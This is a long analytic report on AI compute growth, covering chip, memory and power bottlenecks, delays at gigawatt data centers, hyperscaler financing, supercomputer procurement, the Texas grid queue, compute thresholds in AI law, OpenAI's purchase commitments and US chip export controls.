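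The memory shortage will probably last into 2028. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three main memory makers, told investors that supply would stay tight beyond 2026. It expected the first wafers from its new Idaho factory in mid-2027, and a new factory takes many more months to reach full output. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects processors and memory to still be limiting AI in 2030, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with him.

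Even so, the supply of chips is roughly on course for the 2030 estimate, which had a middle value of 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run. If one developer can use a fifth of the world's chips in a run, the world needs 500 million. Starting from 20 million at the end of 2025, supply would reach 500 million in mid-2030 if it doubled every year. The industry could therefore slow noticeably from 2.5× a year and still make enough chips.

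### Electricity

Power has changed the most since 2024. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI counted 99 AI data centers, most of them in the United States, with a total capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling. Their combined capacity is already about two-thirds of the 30 GW that Sevilla and colleagues expected American AI data centers to have in 2030, and Epoch AI's inventory is far from complete. Epoch AI compares the power needs of all the world's AI chips to New York State's peak demand, about 31 GW.

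Sevilla and colleagues based their estimate on utilities' forecasts, and the grid expands slowly. A transmission line takes about ten years, a new power plant waits about five years for a grid connection, and a large transformer can take two years to arrive. Developers avoided some of these delays by generating their own electricity. For Colossus 2 in Memphis, xAI (now SpaceXAI) installed gas turbines just across the border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

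Developers can afford to pay extra to get power sooner because power plants cost much less than the chips they supply. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that a gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt, while H100s cost about $17,000 per kilowatt of demand. Paying double for a plant in order to start six months earlier therefore adds little to a project's total cost.

Patel thinks the United States can add 20 GW a year from gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades. The country added an average of 25 GW of gas capacity a year between 2000 and 2010. The past two years suggest he is right to worry more about chips than power, at least for the country as a whole, but local opposition can still delay particular sites. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that planners in Wilmington, Ohio, postponed a decision on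 an Amazon data center because of unanswered questions.

A developer that can't get enough power at one site can spread a training run over several. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (Epoch AI, 2025) describes a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first, as they have so far. Colossus 2 had 1,246 MW of computing equipment at the end of November 2026, or about 1.7 GW with cooling and other losses. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin to have 2,263 MW of computing equipment in 2028.

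### From bare land to a gigawatt

Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that data centers take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the first visible land clearing or construction to 1 GW of total power, including cooling. These times were partly forecasts because the sites were still under construction.

The fastest builders started with existing buildings. xAI put Colossus 2 in a warehouse it bought in March 2025, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Colossus 2 passed 1 GW by mid-June 2026, about 15 months after the purchase. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says the company built the first Colossus in 122 days after others had told it to expect 24 months. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where construction began in 2024, took a little over two years to reach about 1 GW. Aigazine's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus II reaches 1 GW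 in just one year* gives about 3 years for Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, 3.6 years for Amazon's in Ridgeland, Mississippi, and 8.7 years for Meta's Prometheus. The Meta count seems to start in 2017, when Meta began the site as a conventional data center.

Planners who watch construction can see most gigawatt sites one to three years before they open, but they may get much less warning when someone converts an existing building.

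### How far the schedules slipped

The November 2025 edition named five sites that would probably reach 1 GW in 2026. The next table compares those dates with the ones in later editions. The outcomes are approximate because they are the estimated power of the computing equipment multiplied by Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling.

| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
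| Amazon, New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | About 2 months |
| xAI, Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Between April and mid-June 2026 | 2–4 months |
| Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta (Fayetteville) | March 2026, borderline | About 0.8 GW at the end of November | 8 months or more |
| Meta, Prometheus | May 2026 | About 0.8 GW at the end of November | 6 months or more |
| OpenAI, Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | About 1 GW by early November | Up to 4 months |

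None of the five was on time, although Epoch AI made these forecasts only two to eight months ahead. Some of the apparent delay is a change in the estimated size. Fairwater Atlanta had the computing power in November that Epoch AI had projected for June, so Microsoft probably finished this phase with less electrical power than the 2025 edition assumed. The estimates of equipment power are also uncertain by a factor of about 1.4, so either of the two unfinished sites could already be at 1 GW.

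Early claims about Colossus 2's capacity far exceeded what satellite images showed. Bisnow cites a SemiAnalysis report that xAI had secured enough power to deploy more than 1 GW at the site before the end of 2025. When Elon Musk later announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, Epoch AI could find only about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. In June 2026 Epoch AI put the site at 830 MW of server power or more, or roughly 1.1 GW with cooling. It drew on a company filing for that estimate, and its own calculations from the site's cooling equipment and gas turbines supported the figure.

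Delays of this size seem to be common. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that about 40% of sites were at risk of delay, based on satellite data from the company SynMax, and that major projects were more than three months late. SemiAnalysis disputes a similar claim, that developers had delayed or canceled half of the American data centers planned for 2026. It argues that most of those projects existed only on paper. It is probably right about speculative projects, which often have no financing or equipment orders, but the five sites in the table were also late, and all of them were well under way.

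A delay at one site matters less to someone forecasting the total. The June 2026 edition gave dated projections for each site, and six sites were due to have at least 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of November.

| Site | Projected in June | Estimated at the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,000,000 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | 1,000,000 | 770,000 |
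| QTS Cedar Rapids | 990,000 | Under 769,000 |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 | 818,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 740,000 | 769,000 |

QTS Cedar Rapids, in Iowa, had less capacity than the fifth-largest site at the end of November. Even if it had none running, the six sites together would have been only 14% below the projection, because extra capacity at Colossus 2 made up for part of the shortfall elsewhere.

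In June, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to stay at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. That would have meant more than a year without a significant new record. Instead, Colossus 2 grew by a third within five months, which put its November size almost exactly on the 3.3× trend for record sites. The list of projects did not include this expansion because an owner can add a phase to an existing campus much faster than anyone can build a new one.

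Epoch AI also expected the record to return to trend with QTS Cedar Rapids, at 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, at 3.7 million in January 2028. Those sizes are about a quarter to a third below the 3.3× trend line, but well above the 2.4 million and 2.7 million implied for the same dates by the 2.5× trend that Pilz and colleagues measured. On current schedules, growth at the largest sites will fall between the two rates.

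Among completion dates further ahead, some have moved later and others earlier. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Microsoft to finish Fairwater Wisconsin in September 2027, but a year later it expected the second quarter of 2028. The first phase had opened only about a month late, so most of the delay is in the later phases. Hyperion's schedule has moved earlier. The article on lead times gave its opening date as late 2029 or 2030, but the November 2026 edition projects 1,632 MW of equipment there in 2028.

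### Whether the money will last

In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter. Capital spending, mostly on data centers and chips, had grown by about 70% a year since the spring of 2023. Operating cash flow, the cash that a company's business brings in before any investment, had grown by about 23% a year.

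The crossing seems to have happened slightly sooner, in the second quarter, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Alphabet was not due to cross until early 2027, but the investment firm Orion reports that the company has already had its first quarter of negative free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) since going public. Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026), and later turned negative. Microsoft's was still positive. All five companies remained profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over the years of its use.

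If both growth rates continued, capital spending would rise about 1.4-fold a year relative to cash flow. A year after spending overtook cash flow, the companies would have to fund 28% of it from other sources, and after two years almost half. They have already started using other sources. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and FactSet (2026) describes a broader shift to debt, share sales and leases.

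*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by Epoch AI, examines whether outsiders will provide enough money for computing, using the AI developer Anthropic as a case study. In November 2025, with less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in computing infrastructure. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the investment.

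Other companies borrow most of this money. One borrows $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays its lenders from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest protected portion but demanded 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection. Five other projects borrowed another $15.2 billion to construct buildings with 1.43 GW of capacity, and Google provides similar support for that debt.

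Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. The case supports this for a leading developer backed by a wealthy supplier. But The Information reports, from a discussion with executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, that capital is now the main bottleneck. These smaller cloud companies have weaker credit than Google or Broadcom, so both views may be accurate for the companies concerned.

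The arrangement also gets harder to repeat as it grows. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW by 2028. That would cost around $900 billion at the prices in the Anthropic deals, which are about $35 billion for chips and $11 billion for buildings per gigawatt. Broadcom's guarantee on the first gigawatt could cost it up to $29 billion, so it could hardly guarantee 20 GW on the same terms. Later deals will therefore depend more on lenders' confidence in AI revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, which helps, but no one has yet seen how lenders in this boom react when revenue disappoints.

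Unlike the other limits, finance can change within months. Most of the Anthropic debt was arranged in early 2026. Lenders could withdraw just as quickly, while the factories and power plants ordered with their money would take years to finish.

### How far ahead a list of projects is useful

| Component | Time to add capacity | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Months | Companies increasingly rely on outside money |
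| Packaging | 1–2 years, judging by past expansions | Has roughly kept pace with demand |
| Wafers, existing factory | About 2 years | AI chips use a growing share |
| Wafers, new factory | 4–5 years | – |
| High-bandwidth memory, new factory | About 3 years | Short, probably into 2028 |
| Gas plant on site | Under 2 years | Developers use these to avoid waiting for the grid |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | About 5 years | – |
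| Transmission line | About 10 years | – |
| Gigawatt data center | 1–3.6 years | Often several months late |

Longer lead times could slow growth even without any single shortage. The article on lead times argues that investors expand in steps of about tenfold and wait to see the returns from each step before the next. Each step needs larger facilities, which take about a year longer to build. On the mid-2025 trend, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing hardware around 2030, and the article's adjustment moves this to about 2035. The argument depends on investors waiting, but Anthropic's lenders committed tens of billions of dollars before its revenue surged. Construction delays are still real, so a planner should allow for some slowdown, though perhaps less than the article suggests.

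The November 2025 edition used a list of projects to forecast that the largest site of 2026 would be Colossus 2, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The estimate at the end of November 2026 was 1.475 million, so the forecast was 5% too low. In this rough comparison, extrapolating from past growth would have been less accurate. A line fitted to the five site records up to October 2025 would have given about 1.8 million, or 22% too high, and the 2.5× trend would have given about 1 million, or a third too low.

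For dates further ahead, the list was no better a guide than extrapolating the growth trend. The same edition listed Fairwater Wisconsin as due for completion in September 2027, with about 5 million H100-equivalents. On the latest schedules, the largest site that month will be Colossus 2, with about 1.8 million, and the 2.5× trend gives 2.1 million.

These are only two comparisons, and the longer one relies on a projected outcome. They suggest that a list of committed projects predicts the largest sites better than a fitted curve for about a year, and perhaps for 18 months if the forecaster adds about four months to each completion date and checks regularly for new phases. Within two to three years, developers can finish sites they have not yet started, so a list made today leaves out a growing share of what will exist. From then on, a curve is more useful for the central estimate, and the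 lead times of factories and power lines help set the upper bound.

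## Planning around a forecast: procurement, electricity, law and contracts

A list of projects is a good guide for about a year, but many commitments run far longer. A laboratory specifies a supercomputer five years before scientists use it, a transmission line takes ten years, and a legislator writes a number into a law that has no end date. Whether such plans still work when the forecast is wrong depends on which quantities the planner fixed early and which could still change.

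### Ordering a supercomputer years ahead

Oak Ridge National Laboratory published its first technical requirements for Discovery, the successor to Frontier, in September 2023, according to The Next Platform. The lab invited bids in July 2024. In October 2025 it announced that HPE would build the machine with AMD chips and deliver it in 2028 (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2025). Scientists will get access in 2029, more than five years after the first requirements. The top machine on the TOP500 has sped up by 1.36× a year since 2013, a rate that compounds to about fivefold over a wait that long. A buyer who specified a speed in 2023 would therefore have had to guess, and the machine in question would have been far faster than any that existed.

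Oak Ridge National Laboratory avoided that guess in its *OLCF-6 Technical Requirements Document* (2024). The document separates mandatory requirements, which a bid must meet or fail, from targets ranked at three levels of importance. The mandatory hardware requirement is a detailed description of the design. Bidders also had to project how fast the machine would run six applications, including simulations of atoms and the training of a language model, and a larger projected improvement made a bid more attractive. The laboratory called it "highly desirable" for the machine to have more memory than Frontier.

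These targets become binding requirements only nine to twelve months before delivery. At a "Technical Decision Point", the laboratory and its supplier revise the targets and settle the final configuration based on current technology and prices. The laboratory also asked for prices for adding or removing racks, memory and network capacity, so that it could resize the machine at that meeting. After delivery, the machine undergoes acceptance tests with benchmarks, deliberately caused failures and long stability runs. The contract therefore ultimately depends on a forecast made about a year ahead.

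Oak Ridge fixed its budget and power limit much earlier. The Department of Energy (2024) planned a fixed-price contract for the machine and, if needed, a second one for engineering work. The power limit was 30–40 MW. If chips improve more slowly than expected, the laboratory gets a smaller machine for the same money. It can probably accept quite a large shortfall, because it expected only modest gains. insideHPC (2024) reported an expected speed-up of three to five times over Frontier, or only 1.2–1.3× a year between Frontier's debut in 2022 and 2028.

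A late delivery would harm the laboratory more than a small machine would. Oak Ridge wants Discovery running before Frontier wears out, and expects Frontier to be near the end of its life by 2028. The 2024 requirements called for delivery in late 2027 or early 2028. The date is now given only as 2028, so the project may be on time or nearly a year behind. If Discovery is late, Oak Ridge can keep Frontier running longer. It also asked bidders to price a sixth and seventh year of maintenance for Discovery, which would let it keep that machine longer if the next one is late.

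Lux, the other machine announced that day, was an attempt to avoid long forecasts. AMD shared the cost and supplied a chip it was already selling. In *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025), the Department of Energy promised Lux for early 2026 and said the new arrangement would cut the time to set up a supercomputer "from years to months". By July 2026 AMD had given October as the starting date, according to 北村 (2026) in *AMD、次世代スーパーコンピューターでGenesis Missionを推進*. Lux opened to scientists on 16 November, according to The Vanguard USA, nearly 13 months after the announcement and at least seven months late.

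That is still far quicker than Discovery, but the department gets only about half of the machine's hours, and AMD gets the rest. The whole machine is also small by commercial standards. Its 8-bit peak of 20 exaflop/s equals that of about 10,000 H100s, or 0.7% of Colossus 2's.

A forecast of public funding failed in Edinburgh. In October 2023 the British government announced an £800 million exascale machine at the University of Edinburgh, to start in 2025. The university had spent £31 million on a building for it when a new government withdrew the funding in August 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics. The science minister, Peter Kyle, argued that the project "did not exist in the first place" because his predecessors had never allocated the money, according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). In 2025 the government restored up to £750 million.

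The present plan requires little progress in chip design. The machine has to do at least one exaflop/s, and EPCC, the university's supercomputing center, will have 24 MW available for it (EPCC 2026). Frontier did 1.1 exaflop/s on 21 MW in 2022, so 24 MW would be enough even if efficiency had not improved since. The schedule is much tighter. EPCC launched the tender in July 2026, expects to name a winner in early 2027 and wants the service running in the first quarter of 2028. According to LBC's *Construction work starts on £750m national supercomputer*, builders hope to finish the new hall by the end of 2027, which leaves about three months to install and test the machine.

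The schedule also has no slack in the changeover from the old national machine, ARCHER2. The research agency UKRI closed it in November 2026, more than a year before its successor can open. EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, calls the decision inexplicable, though he sees one benefit in the long delay, which gave researchers elsewhere time to adapt many common programs to GPUs. Any further delay will lengthen the period in which Britain has no national supercomputing service of this kind. Running ARCHER2 for another year would have been a cheap way to allow for errors in the plan.

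### Electricity forecasts that missed in both directions

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes*, under the headline "Dig more coal – the PCs are coming", that the Internet already used about 8% of American electricity. They thought the digital economy might need half of the grid's output within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked their assumptions, such as 1,000 watts for a personal computer and its accessories, and estimated the Internet's share at nearer 1%. In 2010 data centers used about 2% of the country's electricity, and the total was still far below half with every office and home computer added.

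Power companies did overbuild in those years. They added gas plants at a record pace, and several of them, including Mirant, NRG and Calpine, went bankrupt between 2003 and 2005. Deregulation of the power markets was a much larger cause than forecasts about computers, so the episode is better evidence of the cost of excess capacity than of the harm done by one article.

A more careful forecast was also too high. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that data centers had used 61 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2006 and would use more than 100 TWh in 2011 if existing trends continued. Actual use around 2010 was just under 70 TWh, and Berkeley Lab later found that it grew by only about 4% between 2010 and 2014. Earlier servers had mostly sat idle, but operators had learned to run many customers' programs on one server and had moved work into very large, well-cooled buildings. Eric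 Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the computing done in the world's data centers rose by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by 6%.

Those savings were largely one-time gains, and projections that extended the flat trend were soon wrong. Berkeley Lab's 2024 report estimates that American data centers used 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, in 2023. For 2028 it projects 325 to 580 TWh, or 6.7% to 12%. The ends of the range imply growth of 1.13× and 1.27× a year. Over five years, that difference compounds to a gap of 29 GW in average demand, close to New York State's peak demand.

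The lower end already looks unlikely. The 99 mostly American sites in Epoch AI's November inventory would use about 180 TWh a year at full load, and other American data centers used roughly 130 TWh in 2023. Some of the 99 sites are abroad and none runs at full load all year, but the inventory also omits many sites, and two years of construction remain.

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (April 2025) projects that global data center electricity use will grow from about 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030. By a rough calculation, this assumes that AI's growth slows. If conventional data centers keep using about 350 TWh, about 600 TWh is left for AI in 2030. All AI hardware in place at the end of 2025 would use about 175 TWh a year at full load, and perhaps 120 TWh in practice, so reaching 600 TWh by 2030 requires growth of only 1.3× to 1.4× a year. The total computing power of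 new AI chips has recently grown by 2.5× a year while their efficiency has improved by about 1.4× a year, so their power demand has grown by about 1.8× a year. The agency may well be right that this can't continue, but a utility that plans around the projection is relying on that judgment.

### The Texas queue

Utilities plan from requests to connect to their own network rather than from national totals, and in Texas those requests have lost most of their value as a forecast. By July 2026 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, had received requests for 474 GW, about 90% of it from data centers, according to POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*. The grid's record demand is 91 GW. The data-center requests, about 427 GW, are about fourteen times the power that all the world's AI chips needed, based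 on Epoch AI's comparison of that power with New York's.

Nobody expects most of these projects to exist. A developer who needs one 500 MW site may ask for a connection in four places and build wherever the answer comes first, which puts 2 GW in the queue. Other applicants have no customer and hope to sell their place. Both practices pay better as the wait grows, so a long queue attracts more requests. If each real project files n requests and a share s of all requests is purely speculative, then

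real demand = queue × (1 − s) / n

If each project files two requests and 30% of projects are speculative, the 427 GW total shrinks to about 150 GW, while five requests per project and 70% speculative projects would reduce it to 26 GW. These assumptions are invented, but neither set is absurd, and a planner who sees only the total can't choose between them.

Texas tried to filter the queue with Senate Bill 6, a law passed in June 2025. Anyone who wants to connect 75 MW or more has to control a site, commit money and disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas, but not those in other states, such as Ohio. To enter ERCOT's first joint study of large requests, called Batch Zero, most applicants also had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections*.

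That comes to $50 million for a gigawatt, about 0.1% of the roughly $46 billion cost of its chips and buildings. It should discourage a speculator without funding, but a large company could easily afford several duplicates. Whether it deters large companies depends on how much they get back if they withdraw. Under draft rules described in National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a developer who withdraws would pay the utility's costs and get back only 20% of the remaining security. Critics want a larger refund so that weak projects leave the queue. That would shorten the queue now, but it would also make it cheaper to file duplicates later.

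On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue and stopped new approvals until it was complete. More than 1,800 projects were waiting (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). ERCOT postponed Batch Zero, and developers now had to report their owners, subsidies, water use and power sources. Officials warned that the pause could also affect ERCOT's next long-term forecast, which Texas needs to plan power lines (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

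BNEF analysts estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data-center load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That load is about an eighth of the data-center queue. The two figures may count different things, but the gap suggests that BNEF heavily discounts the requests. The possible cost is about $300 million per gigawatt, six times the security deposit. Developers who generate their own power without a grid connection may escape the order, so the pause also gives developers a reason to leave the system that ERCOT is trying to forecast.

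Senate Bill 6 contains a better remedy for forecast error than the audit. It lets ERCOT tell large users with their own backup generators to draw less power from the grid in an emergency, and it requires grid companies to cut off noncritical new large users when supply runs short. A grid that is 5 GW short for a few dozen hours a year can then manage without 5 GW of new power plants. Planners still need a forecast, but households need not lose power if it is too low.

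### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators who want to regulate the most capable AI models need a test they can apply before anyone has studied the model, and several have chosen training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and report incidents. California's 2025 frontier-model law uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as did a federal export rule that the Trump administration dropped in May 2025.

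A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many. They assumed that the total computing power used for AI would grow by about 4.1× a year, and that developers would use 40% of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for models released in the two years after. Then they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, the models in each tenfold size range had together received roughly 8 to 13 times as much compute as those in the range below. The largest model of the year got between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values. The table gives the median and the 90% interval for the cumulative number of models.

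| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

In the table, about as many models pass 10^26 by the end of 2027 as pass 10^25 by the end of 2025, and the same two-year lag holds between 2026 and 2028. A legislator who raises the threshold tenfold therefore gains about two years before the same number of models pass it.

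Early counts fit the forecast, which was 23 systems above 10^25 at the end of 2024. Epoch AI had found 24. By mid-April 2025 it counted 30, six of them from the previous two months. At that pace the year would have ended at about 55, above the middle forecast but inside the interval. Two systems had passed 10^26. Epoch AI extrapolated to about 30 systems above 10^26 at the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's forecast of 24. Their agreement is weak support because both forecasts come from the same database.

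Kumar and Manning also ran their model for 2020–2023, and every observed count fell inside the intervals. This is weaker evidence than a true hindcast, because they had set the model's values using data from 2017 to 2023. They acknowledge that the database covers only notable models, which tends to make the middle forecasts too low. The growth rate is probably also too low, because they gave three-quarters of the weight to Dean's forecast of AI computing, and new capacity in 2025 grew faster than Dean expected.

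A regulator needs to know how many new cases to expect each year. The middle forecast is that 48 models will cross 10^25 in 2028, and the high forecast is 105. An office that hired for 48 and got 105 would have about 2.2 times the caseload it planned for, which it could probably manage by examining the less worrying models less closely. The actual caseload will differ from these forecasts because models offered only in China don't count in Europe, and companies that substantially modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own.

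GPT-5 is a harder problem for thresholds than a wrong count. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. OpenAI's hardware was growing about fourfold a year, but the company could gain more from extra post-training, in which it trains a model further on problems with checkable answers, than from a larger initial run. It did this with a smaller model, and the result was more capable than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute again, once developers had scaled up post-training.

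So a forecaster could have predicted OpenAI's hardware perfectly and still been wrong about the size of its next model. Kumar and Manning's method depends on stable shares, and the share OpenAI gave to a single released model fell sharply in one year. The case also weakens the reason for the threshold, because if a model can improve while its training compute falls, a system just below 10^26 may be more capable, and more dangerous, than an older one above it. Compute remains a reasonable first filter, because almost nobody builds a leading model with very little of it, but it can't be used to rank the leading models by risk.

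Kumar and Manning examine an alternative threshold that would cover every new model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expect it to cover 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around that forecast. With Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP as the record, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25, between the European and Californian thresholds.

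The stability depends on the record continuing to rise. For 2024, when the largest new model in the data used only 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same rule covers 31 models, because the record had barely risen while other developers caught up. Regulators would also have to know the size of the record run, which companies often keep secret. And the threshold rises whether or not the models below it have become safe. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help someone make a weapon, it can still do so after another company trains one with a hundred times as much compute. A moving threshold suits rules about the most advanced current systems, such as a duty to share test results. A fixed threshold makes more sense for a danger that begins at some level of capability, but legislators should expect it to cover more models over time.

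Under both kinds of law, someone must be able to change the threshold quickly. The European Commission can amend it without a new act of parliament, and California's technology department has to recommend updates every year from 2027. The forecast therefore has to hold for only a year or two, rather than for the life of the statute.

### Developers' purchase commitments

AI developers commit the most money based on these forecasts. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors it would spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030. Many readers took this as a cut of more than half.

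The two figures cover different periods, though, and could describe the same plan. If spending grows by 1.23× a year and totals $1.4 trillion over eight years, the first five years account for $600 billion. OpenAI may also have reduced its plans, but the totals alone don't show that. Much of the original sum was planned for the 2030s, and no forecast of AI hardware or revenue that far ahead is very reliable.

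Much of the nearer spending is under contract. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle, $250 billion from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon. Part of this roughly $588 billion falls after 2030. If demand disappoints, OpenAI can't simply order less the next year. It would have to renegotiate, and suppliers might accept a smaller contract if the alternative were OpenAI's bankruptcy.

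How much to order depends on the cost of each kind of mistake as well as on the forecast. Economists use a simple rule for such cases, named after a newspaper seller who has to decide how many copies to buy each morning. The buyer should order enough that

probability of having enough = cost of a shortage / (cost of a shortage + cost of a surplus)

with both costs measured per unit. At the prices in the Anthropic deals, a gigawatt costs about $8 billion a year if the owner spreads $35 billion of chips over five years and $11 billion of buildings over fifteen or more. An idle gigawatt loses that sum. A missing gigawatt loses the revenue it would have earned, less the $8 billion. The table tries two assumptions about revenue and two about what happens to a surplus. It also assumes that demand three years ahead typically differs from the middle forecast by a factor of three, similar to the error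 calculated earlier for hardware.

| Revenue per gigawatt a year | Surplus capacity | Best probability of having enough | Best order, relative to middle forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Idle | 20% | 0.4× |
| $10 billion | Rented out at half cost | 33% | 0.6× |
| $20 billion | Idle | 60% | 1.3× |
| $20 billion | Rented out at half cost | 75% | 2.1× |

The forecast is the same in every row, but the best order varies fivefold. Two developers with the same demand forecast can therefore rationally make very different commitments. A company that expects high margins, or fears losing customers for good when it runs out of capacity, should order more than it expects to need.

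The rule leaves out two dangers, and both are reasons to order less. A company can most easily rent out surplus chips when other companies are short of them, but a general fall in demand would leave them all with idle chips. The rule also treats a loss of $80 billion as ten times as bad as a loss of $8 billion, even though the larger loss could end the company. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote *AI and Compute* and now runs Anthropic, said in an interview in February 2026 that if he bought computing to match revenue of $1 trillion and earned $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. By his account, a company placing an order of this size could survive only an error smaller than a factor of 1.25, while the typical error three years ahead is more than twice as large.

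Developers can reduce the risk by committing in stages, much as Oak Ridge does. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with AMD covers 6 GW of chips over several years, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million of its shares at a nominal price, in portions that depend partly on how much hardware OpenAI has installed. This gives OpenAI a reason to continue if demand holds up, while limiting how many shares AMD gives away if demand weakens.

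## Attempts to steer the growth

Staged contracts and revisable legal thresholds help people adapt to whatever growth occurs. Governments sometimes want to change the growth itself, by slowing it or deciding which countries get the machines. The best evidence on whether they can comes from US restrictions on AI chip sales to China, in place since October 2022.

### Why hardware looks governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through hardware. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a trained model, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. Chips are also easy to count, and their speed is easy to measure. Large-scale training takes thousands of them and enough electricity to attract attention. A few firms dominate chip design, chip manufacturing and the production of machines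 that print the finest circuits, so a government with influence over those firms can influence every buyer.

Sastry and colleagues list "changing the overall pace of AI progress" among the possible uses of this influence, along with moving AI development between countries, though they disagree among themselves about which uses would be desirable. They also say control could fail because better chips and algorithms reduce the hardware a developer needs, some dangerous models need little hardware, and restrictions give people a reason to smuggle chips or set up their own suppliers. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, each less conspicuous than one large campus.

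A simple formula shows how far better algorithms weaken control:

delay in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ restricted developer's compute) / ln(yearly efficiency gain)

If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year for everyone, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing is about two years behind, and one with a hundredth is about four years behind. Making a restriction ten times harsher therefore adds only about two years of delay.

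The actual delay may be even shorter. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored about as well on cyber tasks as the best proprietary models had six to seven months earlier. Chinese developers can learn from Western models and rent chips abroad, so their progress doesn't depend only on the hardware in China.

### How the American limits work

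The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires exporters to get a license for chips above certain limits. The main one is a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. It does twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. A maker can't get a chip under the limit just by quoting its speed in a different format.

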